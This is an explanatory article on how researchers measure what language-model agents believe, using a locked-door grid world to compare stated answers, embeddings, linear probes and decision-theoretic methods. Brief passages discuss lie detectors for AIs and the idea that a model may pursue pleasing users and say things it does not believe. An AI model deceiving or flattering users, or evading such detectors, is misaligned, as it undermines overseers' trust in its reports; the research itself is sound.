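# Measuring what a language model agent believes with behavioural tests, output embeddings and probes

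## What is being measured and how a measurement is validated

A language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next and adding one. A language model agent is a language model whose output also triggers actions, such as calls to software tools or moves in a game. Researchers often describe these agents in terms of belief, writing for example that an agent believes a file exists or that a persuasive document changed its mind. Some try to measure these beliefs, mainly using three kinds of evidence: how well an agent's answers and actions fit together, how similar the texts it produces are, and the numbers inside the model while it runs.

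### One agent and one door

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters. A locked door blocks the route to the goal, and the agent has to walk over a key before it can pass. At each step the model receives the current grid and a note on whether it holds the key, but no record of earlier steps. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a move left, right, up or down. We can use the proposition that the door is open to compare what each kind of measurement would record.

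The simplest way to measure what an agent believes is to ask it. Okcu and colleagues asked "Given the current grid only, is any door currently open?" and allowed yes, no or unknown. The reply is a stated belief. A behavioural consistency test also compares the reply with the agent's other replies and its moves. An agent that answers "no" and then heads for the key is acting consistently with its answer. If it instead keeps walking into the door, its answer and its moves conflict, and researchers have to decide which is better evidence of what it believes.

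That experiment did not use output embeddings, but it could have. A researcher would take the reasoning that the agent wrote before its move, use a separate program to turn it into a list of numbers, and compare that list with one made from another text, such as the agent's reasoning ten steps earlier. The resulting score measures how similar the two passages are, but it doesn't show whether the door is locked or open in either passage. Two passages about doors and keys can be very similar even if the door is locked in one and open in the other.

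For the last kind of measurement, Okcu and colleagues saved the numbers the model computes at three of its processing stages (layers 7, 15 and 23) and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from them whether the door was open. The probe outputs a probability, such as 0.97. Okcu and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is available inside the model, not that the model uses it to choose a move.

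### Tokens, activations and instances

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two operations in each layer: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then combines and enriches that information. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

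Activations are the numbers that the model computes along the way. They differ with every text, whereas the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed while the model is in use. There are a great many activations. In gpt-oss-20b each token has 2,880 of them at each layer, and the probes of Okcu and colleagues took in three tokens together, or 8,640 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

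p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the vector of activations, and w and b are the coefficients that the probe learned from labelled examples. The probe separates "open" from "locked" along the direction of w.

A text-embedding model takes a whole passage and returns a single vector, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes using these vectors to check whether a model's answers keep their meaning when a question is reworded. Each answer is treated as a point in space, and the more widely the points scatter, the more the meaning has changed. A common measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Output embeddings are easy to confuse with activations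 because both are lists of numbers, but activations come from inside the agent while it works, whereas an output embedding is computed by a separate program from only the text the agent wrote.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the user's messages, results from tools, and its own output so far. An instance is a model together with one particular text in that window. One instance of gpt-oss-20b may be processing a grid with a locked door while another processes a grid with an open one, so a question about what gpt-oss-20b believes about the door must specify the instance. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin point out that hardware is an awkward candidate for what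 users talk to, because a data centre can spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on one chip.

The same difficulty arises in experiments. Okcu and colleagues asked the agent about the door in a separate run from the one in which it chose its move, so strictly the answer and the move came from two instances, and the answer may draw on information that had no influence on the move. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) also found that inferred beliefs shifted during a model's reasoning, so a measurement at the start of a long chain of reasoning may not describe the instance that acts at the end.

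### Belief and its neighbours

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, although philosophers disagree about what a system must be like to have beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A belief must at least be true to count as knowledge. An assertion is something a speaker puts forward as true, whether or not the speaker believes it. A preference ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them, not by how likely they are.

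Decision theory shows how credence and preference combine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, start from the textbook rule that an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

Σ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ)

The sum runs over possible states of the world θ. P(θ | x) is the agent's credence in a state after it has received the information x, and u(a, θ) is how much the agent values taking action a in that state. Yamin and colleagues distinguish this credence from the probability the agent reports when asked and from the probability the evidence supports. An agent can sincerely hold a badly mistaken credence, and it can report a probability that plays no role in its decisions.

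Suppose getting through the door at once is worth 10 to the agent, bumping into a locked door is worth −1, and fetching the key first is worth 4 whether or not the door is locked. If p is the agent's credence that the door is open, trying the door has an expected value of 10p − (1 − p), which is higher than the value of fetching the key when p is above about 0.45. If getting through at once is worth 20 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.24. An observer who sees the agent try the door therefore cannot tell whether it is fairly confident that the door is open or places a high value on getting through quickly. A single action almost never reveals a belief by itself, because a different assumption about the agent's preferences will usually explain the action equally well.

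### Reliability, and the missing criterion

A measurement is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives much the same result. A single answer from a language model can be unreliable because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Even without this randomness, the result depends on how the answer is chosen. Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on 33 grid positions they had picked out as prone to failure. The model was right about whether the key was in a neighbouring cell 67.4% of the time when they took its single most probable answer, and 97.0% of the time when they took the most common of ten random draws. A researcher who used only the single most probable answer would have attributed many more false beliefs about the key to the agent.

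A measurement must be valid as well as reliable, meaning that it measures what researchers say it measures. For example, the grid marks a locked door with one letter and an open door with another. A probe that had only learned to detect the letter would give consistent, correct outputs without showing that the agent had concluded anything about the door.

The usual way to validate an instrument is to compare it with a better one, which psychologists call a criterion. No criterion exists for the beliefs of a language model. In the grid world, researchers know whether the door is open, but this doesn't tell them what the agent believes. If the agent misreads the grid and forms a false belief about the door, a probe that still matches the door's true state has measured the belief incorrectly. This is a problem for probes in general, because researchers normally train them on labels of what is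 true. Yamin and colleagues point out that such labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran into the same problem when they looked for clear examples of lying on which to test lie detectors. To label an output a lie, a researcher has to establish that the model believed something else. An observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour by assuming that it is hungry or afraid, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. When a chatbot contradicts itself, the observer also has only two pieces of text, and no action that would show which one the model believes.

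Smith and colleagues suspect that in some cases there may be no fact about which of several beliefs a person holds. In their example, a man who has left his keycard at home could be said to believe that it is on the bed, on some flat surface, or in a coat pocket, and several such attributions predict everything he will do. Researchers can't create a criterion by training a chosen belief into a model, because they would have to use the same doubtful instruments to check whether the training had worked.

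Human beliefs can't be observed directly either, a problem economists have long faced. They often judge a method of eliciting beliefs by how well its results predict what people do. But they can also pay people for accurate reports and assume that people prefer more money to less, both of which are hard to do with a language model.

### Building a case without a criterion

Psychologists faced this general problem with traits such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called an attribute that researchers postulate to explain test results a construct. Construct validity concerns whether a test reflects the construct its users have in mind. Cronbach and Meehl held that evidence for construct validity has to come from many results taken together.

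In their main illustration, an imaginary test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no linear relation.) X might measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. It also correlates .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Given these further results, ambition looks like a poor explanation and anxiety a fairly good one.

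Validating a test of anxiety depends on a theory, even a sketchy one, about what anxious people do. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that tie a construct to observations and to other constructs. A modest network for an agent's belief that a door is locked might include the predictions that the agent will give the same answer when the question is reworded, go for the key, change its answer when someone redraws the door as open, and keep its answer when someone redraws a distant wall. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in one of the measures or in the theory that linked them. Even if the predictions hold, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

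They did not think this hopeless, and gave temperature as an example. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and showed other regularities, such as melting points, more clearly. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why thermometers worked, and touch was no longer the standard. Belief measurement in language models has no such theory yet. Psychology also has a patchy record of validating its measures. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

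### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. They placed reliability and validity on one scale, according to how similar the methods of measurement are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. Validity shows in agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible, which is called convergent validity. A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means that it should not correlate strongly with measures of things it is meant to be distinct from.

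Both matter because every score depends on the method as well as the trait. An anxiety questionnaire score, for example, reflects both how anxious respondents are and how they tend to fill in questionnaires. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske measured at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is part of the invented example they used to explain it.

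| | Trait A, method 1 | Trait B, method 1 | Trait A, method 2 | Trait B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | .89 | | | |
| Trait B, method 1 | .51 | .89 | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | .57 | .22 | .93 | |
| Trait B, method 2 | .22 | .57 | .68 | .94 |

The diagonal values, from .89 to .94, are the reliabilities. The two values of .57 are the convergent correlations, between measures of the same trait by different methods. They should be well above zero and above .22, the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. A harder test is that they should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They exceed the .51 for method 1 but not the .68 for method 2, so sharing method 2 raises a correlation more than sharing a trait does. Finally, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same whichever methods are used.

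Real data were often worse than the invented numbers. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78. On their own, these ratings would have looked orderly and impressive, but children's ratings on a trait never correlated above .16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

For belief, the methods in the matrix would be answers, embeddings and probes. Each method would also have to be used to measure something other than belief, such as a text's topic or length. Otherwise, two methods could agree closely because both are sensitive to topic.

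### What happened when researchers tried this on AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and developers routinely cite benchmark scores as measures of concepts such as reasoning or bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure the concepts they are labelled with. Nobody had designed those benchmarks to cross every concept with every method, so the team adapted the matrix. They sorted the benchmarks by concept, 17 under four capability concepts and 39 under seven safety concepts, ranked the models on each benchmark, and correlated the rankings. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, which left 48.

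Safety benchmarks often converged poorly, with correlations near zero or negative among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content. Among capability benchmarks, those for reasoning correlated with those for knowledge about as strongly as with each other, so the results did not support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate.

The scoring method had a large effect on how benchmarks correlated. For a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues used shared concept and shared scoring format to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of .275 against .138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether another language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to .526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

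Some individual labels were also inaccurate. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct reply is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. The results did support some distinctions between labels. Scores on benchmarks for refusing too much had a strong negative correlation with scores on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, as their designers had intended.

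Sound safety benchmarks can still agree weakly, since "bias" may cover several things that need not correlate. Strong agreement is also open to doubt because it may reflect general ability, whose effect Desai and colleagues did not remove. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a model's size predicts its scores so well that statistical estimates of its separate capabilities can become estimates of its size. The same could happen to belief measures if researchers compared them only across models, because larger models may do better on all of them for reasons largely unrelated to belief. Researchers can hold size constant by comparing the measures over many propositions within a single model.

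## What philosophical accounts of belief count as evidence

To check whether a test measures belief, researchers need a theory of what believers say and do. Philosophers offer several, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that none is universally accepted. Most philosophers agree that a belief is an attitude towards a proposition, such as the proposition that the door is open, but they disagree about what having that attitude consists in. If it consists in being in some internal state, a probe might detect the belief itself, and the agent's moves are effects of that belief. If it consists in a pattern of behaviour, the moves are part of the belief, and a probe is useful only if it helps to predict them.

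### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists hold that an agent believes the door is locked if it has an internal state that represents the door as locked and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Beliefs and desires must be states with content that can be evaluated, as a belief can be judged true or false. They must cause things. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them, for example that someone who wants to get through a locked door and believes a key will open it tends to fetch the key.

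A successful probe is weak evidence that a model meets these conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have held only the list of moves, from which the probe had learned to work out the board. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the board. It is less clear whether the model reasons with that representation in anything like the everyday way, because later work suggests that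 it picks moves using thousands of one-off rules.

In some agents, the best candidates for beliefs are sentences in a file. Park and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent keeps a running record of its observations and plans in English and consults it when deciding what to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these sentences meet all three of Fodor's conditions. If they are right, a researcher who probes only the underlying model's activations could miss much of what the agent believes.

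A representation that affects behaviour need not be a belief. People can represent a door as open when they only imagine it open or suppose so for the sake of argument. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), belief differs from other representations because its standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a related worry about acceptance, which means treating a proposition as settled for practical purposes whether or not one believes it. Suppose an agent's instructions tell it to treat every door as locked. It may then have an internal state that represents this door as locked and makes it look for the key, even if it doesn't believe the door is locked. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the evidence and the practical stakes. A belief should respond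 to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes.

For a representationalist, the most direct evidence comes from probing activations and editing them. Answers and moves are indirect evidence because they are effects of the representation, and output embeddings are more indirect still. If researchers edited the activations to reverse the probe's reading and the agent still answered and moved exactly as before, that would count against attributing the belief. The state they had found would not be affecting the agent's behaviour, though the agent might still represent the door somewhere else.

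### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists think that a belief consists of dispositions, with no further state behind them. Gilbert Ryle, who made the view famous in 1949, held that believing the ice is thin is being prone to skate warily, warn others and shudder at the thought of falling in. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) develops the idea by associating each belief with a stereotype, a cluster of things that a believer is apt to do, think and feel. The better someone fits the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that they have the belief.

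On this account, some questions about belief have no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel's main example, from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but habitually acts as if they were not. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. The same goes for an agent that answers "locked" when asked about a door but keeps walking into it. A representationalist would ask whether the answer or the movement reflects what the agent represents. Schwitzgebel would treat both as part of the agent's overall pattern of dispositions, which is mixed.

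On a dispositional account, a behavioural consistency test samples the belief itself, although only in the few situations the researcher thought to try. A probe is indirect evidence, and its value depends on how well it predicts what the agent would do in other situations. What an agent writes is also behaviour, but the cosine similarity of output embeddings is a poor summary of it because it can miss a contradiction. One inconsistency would make the agent an in-between case of believing. Researchers could deny that it has the belief at all only if its answers and actions showed little sign of it across many wordings and tasks.

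Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include conscious experiences, which none of the three kinds of measurement detects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer, however well it behaved. They doubt that experience belongs in the account, and point to philosophers who leave it out. Robert Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that even a simple program trained by trial and error might meet this standard.

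*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) rejects Schwitzgebel's account. Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial, in contrast with "deep" accounts that identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern of dispositions. The dispute matters for measurement because two agents could behave identically in every test for different internal reasons, and on a deep account only one of them might have the belief.

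### Belief as part of the best interpretation

Interpretationists approach belief as an observer trying to make sense of a stranger would. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and has to work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time. He thought a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about the speaker's meanings and beliefs. For Daniel Dennett, a system is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder start from a definition in Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which says that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

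Dennett's standard for "sufficiently well" was that beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. One can predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to report this, but the supposition is unnecessary. A behavioural test therefore has to show that a belief explains what an agent does better than a rival explanation. If an agent goes for the key whenever the word "locked" appears in its prompt, even in a sentence about some other door, a simple rule about that word predicts its moves better than a belief does. By contrast, one of the Smallville agents invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party and asked what activities they would like, and little would connect these conversations without its goal of planning the party.

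For an interpretationist, behavioural tests are again direct evidence of belief. Probes can suggest what an agent will do next, but interpretationism doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal state. Output embeddings are hard for a follower of Davidson to use as evidence, because they represent the agent's words by what other people mean by them, and what the agent means by them is part of what the interpreter is supposed to establish.

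Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models. If a small change of wording makes a model behave very differently, no single set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. They suggest two possible replies. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is to say that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. On the second reply, contradictory answers in a consistency test can be lies, so they no longer count against the model having a belief, and researchers need independent evidence of what it wants.

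Some philosophers accept that these predictions succeed but reject the conclusion. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) argues that a chatbot's persona is a fictional character that the model generates. Readers can use Sherlock Holmes's beliefs to predict what he will do without supposing that the book itself believes anything.

### Credences worked out from choices

In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) found a way to separate an agent's confidence that a door is open from its eagerness to get through, using only the agent's preferences. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* stresses that he wanted such a method because, without a psychological way of measuring belief, it means little to say that someone ought to believe something to a certain degree.

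Ramsey's method begins with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, but is indifferent between getting A on heads and B on tails and getting them the other way round. Its credence in heads must then be one half. The researcher can use this coin to measure how much the agent values other things, because an outcome that it likes exactly as much as a coin toss between A and B must lie halfway between them in value. After that, the researcher looks for a point of indifference between some outcome C for certain and a gamble that gives A if a proposition p is true and B if it is false. The agent's credence in p is

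(u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

where u is the value of each outcome to the agent. In the door example, where the three outcomes were worth 10, −1 and 4, an agent that is indifferent between trying the door and fetching the key has a credence of 5/11 that the door is open, which is the threshold of about 0.45 again.

Leonard Savage built a more general theory in the 1950s. He proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it had a single set of credences and were maximising expected utility. One axiom implies that if an agent would fetch the key if it knew the door was open, and also if it knew the door was locked, then it should fetch the key when it doesn't know which is true.

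The words "as if" leave open whether the credences are anything more than a convenient description. Ramsey first understood them psychologically, but in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he took them instead to express a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

In this tradition the best evidence is a set of choices made under different payoffs. A probability that the agent reports, or that a probe produces, is indirect evidence that researchers can check against those choices. Embeddings of the agent's text have no role. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, that would count against giving it credences. So would an apparent credence that a door is open if it changed with the prizes on offer. Smolin and Wilder point out that humans also show contradictions like those between what language models say and do. Because humans fail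 these consistency tests too, it is more useful to measure how often and by how much an agent's choices are inconsistent.

### Whether language models could have beliefs at all

Some sceptics think that language models are the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model with nothing added to it doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped them leave descendants. Similarly, a model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook may do better if it has worked out some physics.

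An experiment described by Goldstein and Levinstein suggests that training can have this sort of effect. Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the model memorised the examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method, which places numbers around a circle and adds by moving along it. It then discarded the memorised answers. This doesn't show that the model believed anything about numbers, and Herrmann and Levinstein are also open to the possibility that language models have no belief-like representations. Their reply shows that the training goal can't settle whether models have such representations, so the question has to be investigated by experiment.

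Bender and Koller (2020) made a different objection. They argued that a language model that has only ever received text cannot connect words to things. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph while a very intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. The octopus learns the patterns so well that it can imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The octopus has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands, so on their argument it cannot know what the description refers to.

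Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view about what the octopus can represent, but they see several gaps in the argument. Cats cause people to write about cats, so a model's internal states are connected to cats, though less directly than by sight. The octopus might also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Shai and colleagues (2024) found something like this on a small scale. They trained models on sequences from a process with hidden states, and the activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. The objection is also weaker against models that take in images and against agents that act. An agent that tries to open a file and gets an error message has received information from the file system itself.

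Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models lack those intentions. If so, an agent that replies "no" hasn't said that the door is locked. This would weaken stated beliefs and output embeddings as evidence more than it would weaken activations or moves. Goldstein and Levinstein treat meaning and belief as separate questions. Someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically may mean nothing by them but still has beliefs.

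As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions, without first choosing a theory of belief for the models to satisfy. This is a natural way to reason about people, but a sceptic will say that it assumes too much about models, because the dispute is over whether a model is really answering a question or only producing text that looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever also use a "holistic" account of desire, on which a system has to show enough of a list of typical features, none of them essential. If belief works the same way, failing one test would rarely show that a model lacks beliefs.

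### Looking inside or watching what agents do

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed looking for beliefs inside models because they thought the usual behavioural evidence was too limited. They wrote in 2024 that language models do no long-term planning, have no bodies, and only output probabilities for the next token. They also thought it was unclear whether models have preferences, which Ramsey's method requires.

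Nor do the payments that economists use to elicit honest reports work on a model. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. For a person with credence p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

which is highest when x equals p. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Researchers can describe this scheme to a language model, but the model never receives the money, and there is little reason to think it would care.

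Researchers, however, have far better access to the inside of a model than to a brain. They can read every activation, change any of them and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommended searching for an internal mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They proposed four criteria for recognising one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They accepted that many theories of belief don't require such a mechanism. Their argument was about where to find good evidence, so it depends on how much models can do.

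The point about limited behaviour is less convincing now. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe coding agents that break a large goal into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. This gives an observer much more evidence than answers to questions do. For example, an agent that checks whether a file exists before using it is behaving as if it were unsure, whatever it says about its confidence. Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations because users set the agents' goals, each session starts from scratch, and training may have produced only shallow habits that depend on the prompt. They also consider behavioural evidence much more limited for language models than for humans, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of coding agents.

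Herrmann and Levinstein list the ease of resetting a model among the reasons for optimism about studying its internals. It helps behavioural research at least as much, because a researcher can run the same agent a hundred times from the same starting point and change one sentence in its instructions, which nobody can do with a person.

Tool use does much less to solve the problem of payment. Deleting a file has real consequences, but an observer who infers a belief from that action still has to assume something about what the agent wants. Stating the payoffs in the prompt helps if the agent adopts them as its goals. Smolin and Wilder did this with hypothetical bets, and the strongest models' choices largely fitted a single inferred degree of belief. That result supports the belief and the assumed goals together, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their findings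 and still deny that the models believe anything. The best remaining reason to examine a model's internal states is that researchers can read a probe without first assuming what the agent wants.

They do have to assume that the probe has found the right thing, which complete access to the numbers doesn't guarantee. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe trained to detect truth might have learned to detect what experts widely believe, since the two coincide for most sentences. Some philosophers also think that beliefs can be fragmented, so that a person has one belief at work and a conflicting one at home. If an agent's beliefs are fragmented, a probe tested in one setting would miss the conflict, and only observation across many settings would reveal it.

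In the locked-door example, a researcher could combine evidence from the agent's moves and its activations by recording both under two kinds of change. The first changes the evidence about the door while keeping the payoffs fixed, and the second changes the payoffs while keeping the evidence about the door fixed. The moves may change in both cases, because a larger payoff can make it worth trying a door that is probably locked. If a probe measures the agent's credence, its output should change only when the evidence about the door changes.

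## Inferring a belief from many answers and choices

Many combinations of belief and preference could explain a single choice by an agent, so researchers who study behaviour ask about the same proposition in several ways, set several decisions that depend on it, and check whether a single belief could account for all the results. These tests use only a model's outputs, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose activations they can't see.

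### Rewording, negation and entailment

The simplest test is to ask the same question repeatedly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model named Marcelo Viana all 30 times, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other agents agreed on Palis. Misleading context reduced its accuracy on the 995 questions from 100% to 33.8%. The model may still have believed its first answers, since people also change their minds when everyone around them disagrees. But giving the same answer 30 times is a poor guide to how easily the model will abandon it.

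A paraphrase check rewords a question while trying to keep its meaning, but rewording can change the meaning by accident. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, therefore left the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They drew 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without, and scored each question by how little its answers shifted.

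Stable answers were more often correct. Averaged over 16 models, a correct answer to an arithmetic problem had a higher stability score than an incorrect one about 92% of the time. The figure was 84% for an ordinary paraphrase check and 53% for the model's own stated confidence, where guessing would give 50%. On school statistics questions, the figure for stability was only 60%. A firmly held false belief should be just as stable as a true one, but Wu and colleagues would have to count it as a failure of their score.

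In a negation check, researchers ask a model about a proposition and its opposite. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For each text and label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. When they read the answers by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. A researcher who had asked only the first question would have recorded disbelief in all 196. When the model wrote its probabilities out as text, the probabilities for the two questions were both above or both below 50% in only 57 pairs, so many of the contradictions depended on how the researchers read the answers.

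Entailment checks test whether an agent also believes what follows from a belief. For example, an agent that believes the door is locked should also believe that walking into it will fail. Xu and colleagues built a looser version of this check using 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions on its prerequisites, implications and associations. They scored each fact by multiplying the share of correct answers to its main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its related questions. They then retested a model on facts it had always answered correctly, after showing it misleading discussion among other agents. The accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3 fell by 11.3 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 22.6 points on the 35% with the lowest.

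Answers to related questions therefore provide information that repeating the same question does not. But this score, too, gives credit only for correct answers. A test of belief would have to compare the related answers with what the model's own main answer implies.

### Probabilities that should fit together

Credences have to meet stricter requirements than yes-or-no answers. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, and so must those of any set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case. A proposition also can't be more probable than something it entails. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%.

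An agent that breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple example. Exactly one of A and B will happen, and an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.5. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if B happens. It pays $1.10 for the pair and always gets back $1.

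Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events, using 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the forecasts broke the rules of probability in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, this fell to 10% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a single set for Gemma 4 31B. They take this to mean that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

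When a model gives probabilities that add up to 1 in a single conversation, the result is hard to interpret as evidence of belief. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true. A model with its earlier answer of 0.6 for A in context can calculate that B should get 0.4, whatever probability it would have given B if asked about B alone. Asking about A and B in separate conversations prevents this, but each conversation is with a separate instance of the model, so a mismatch might mean only that different instances have different credences.

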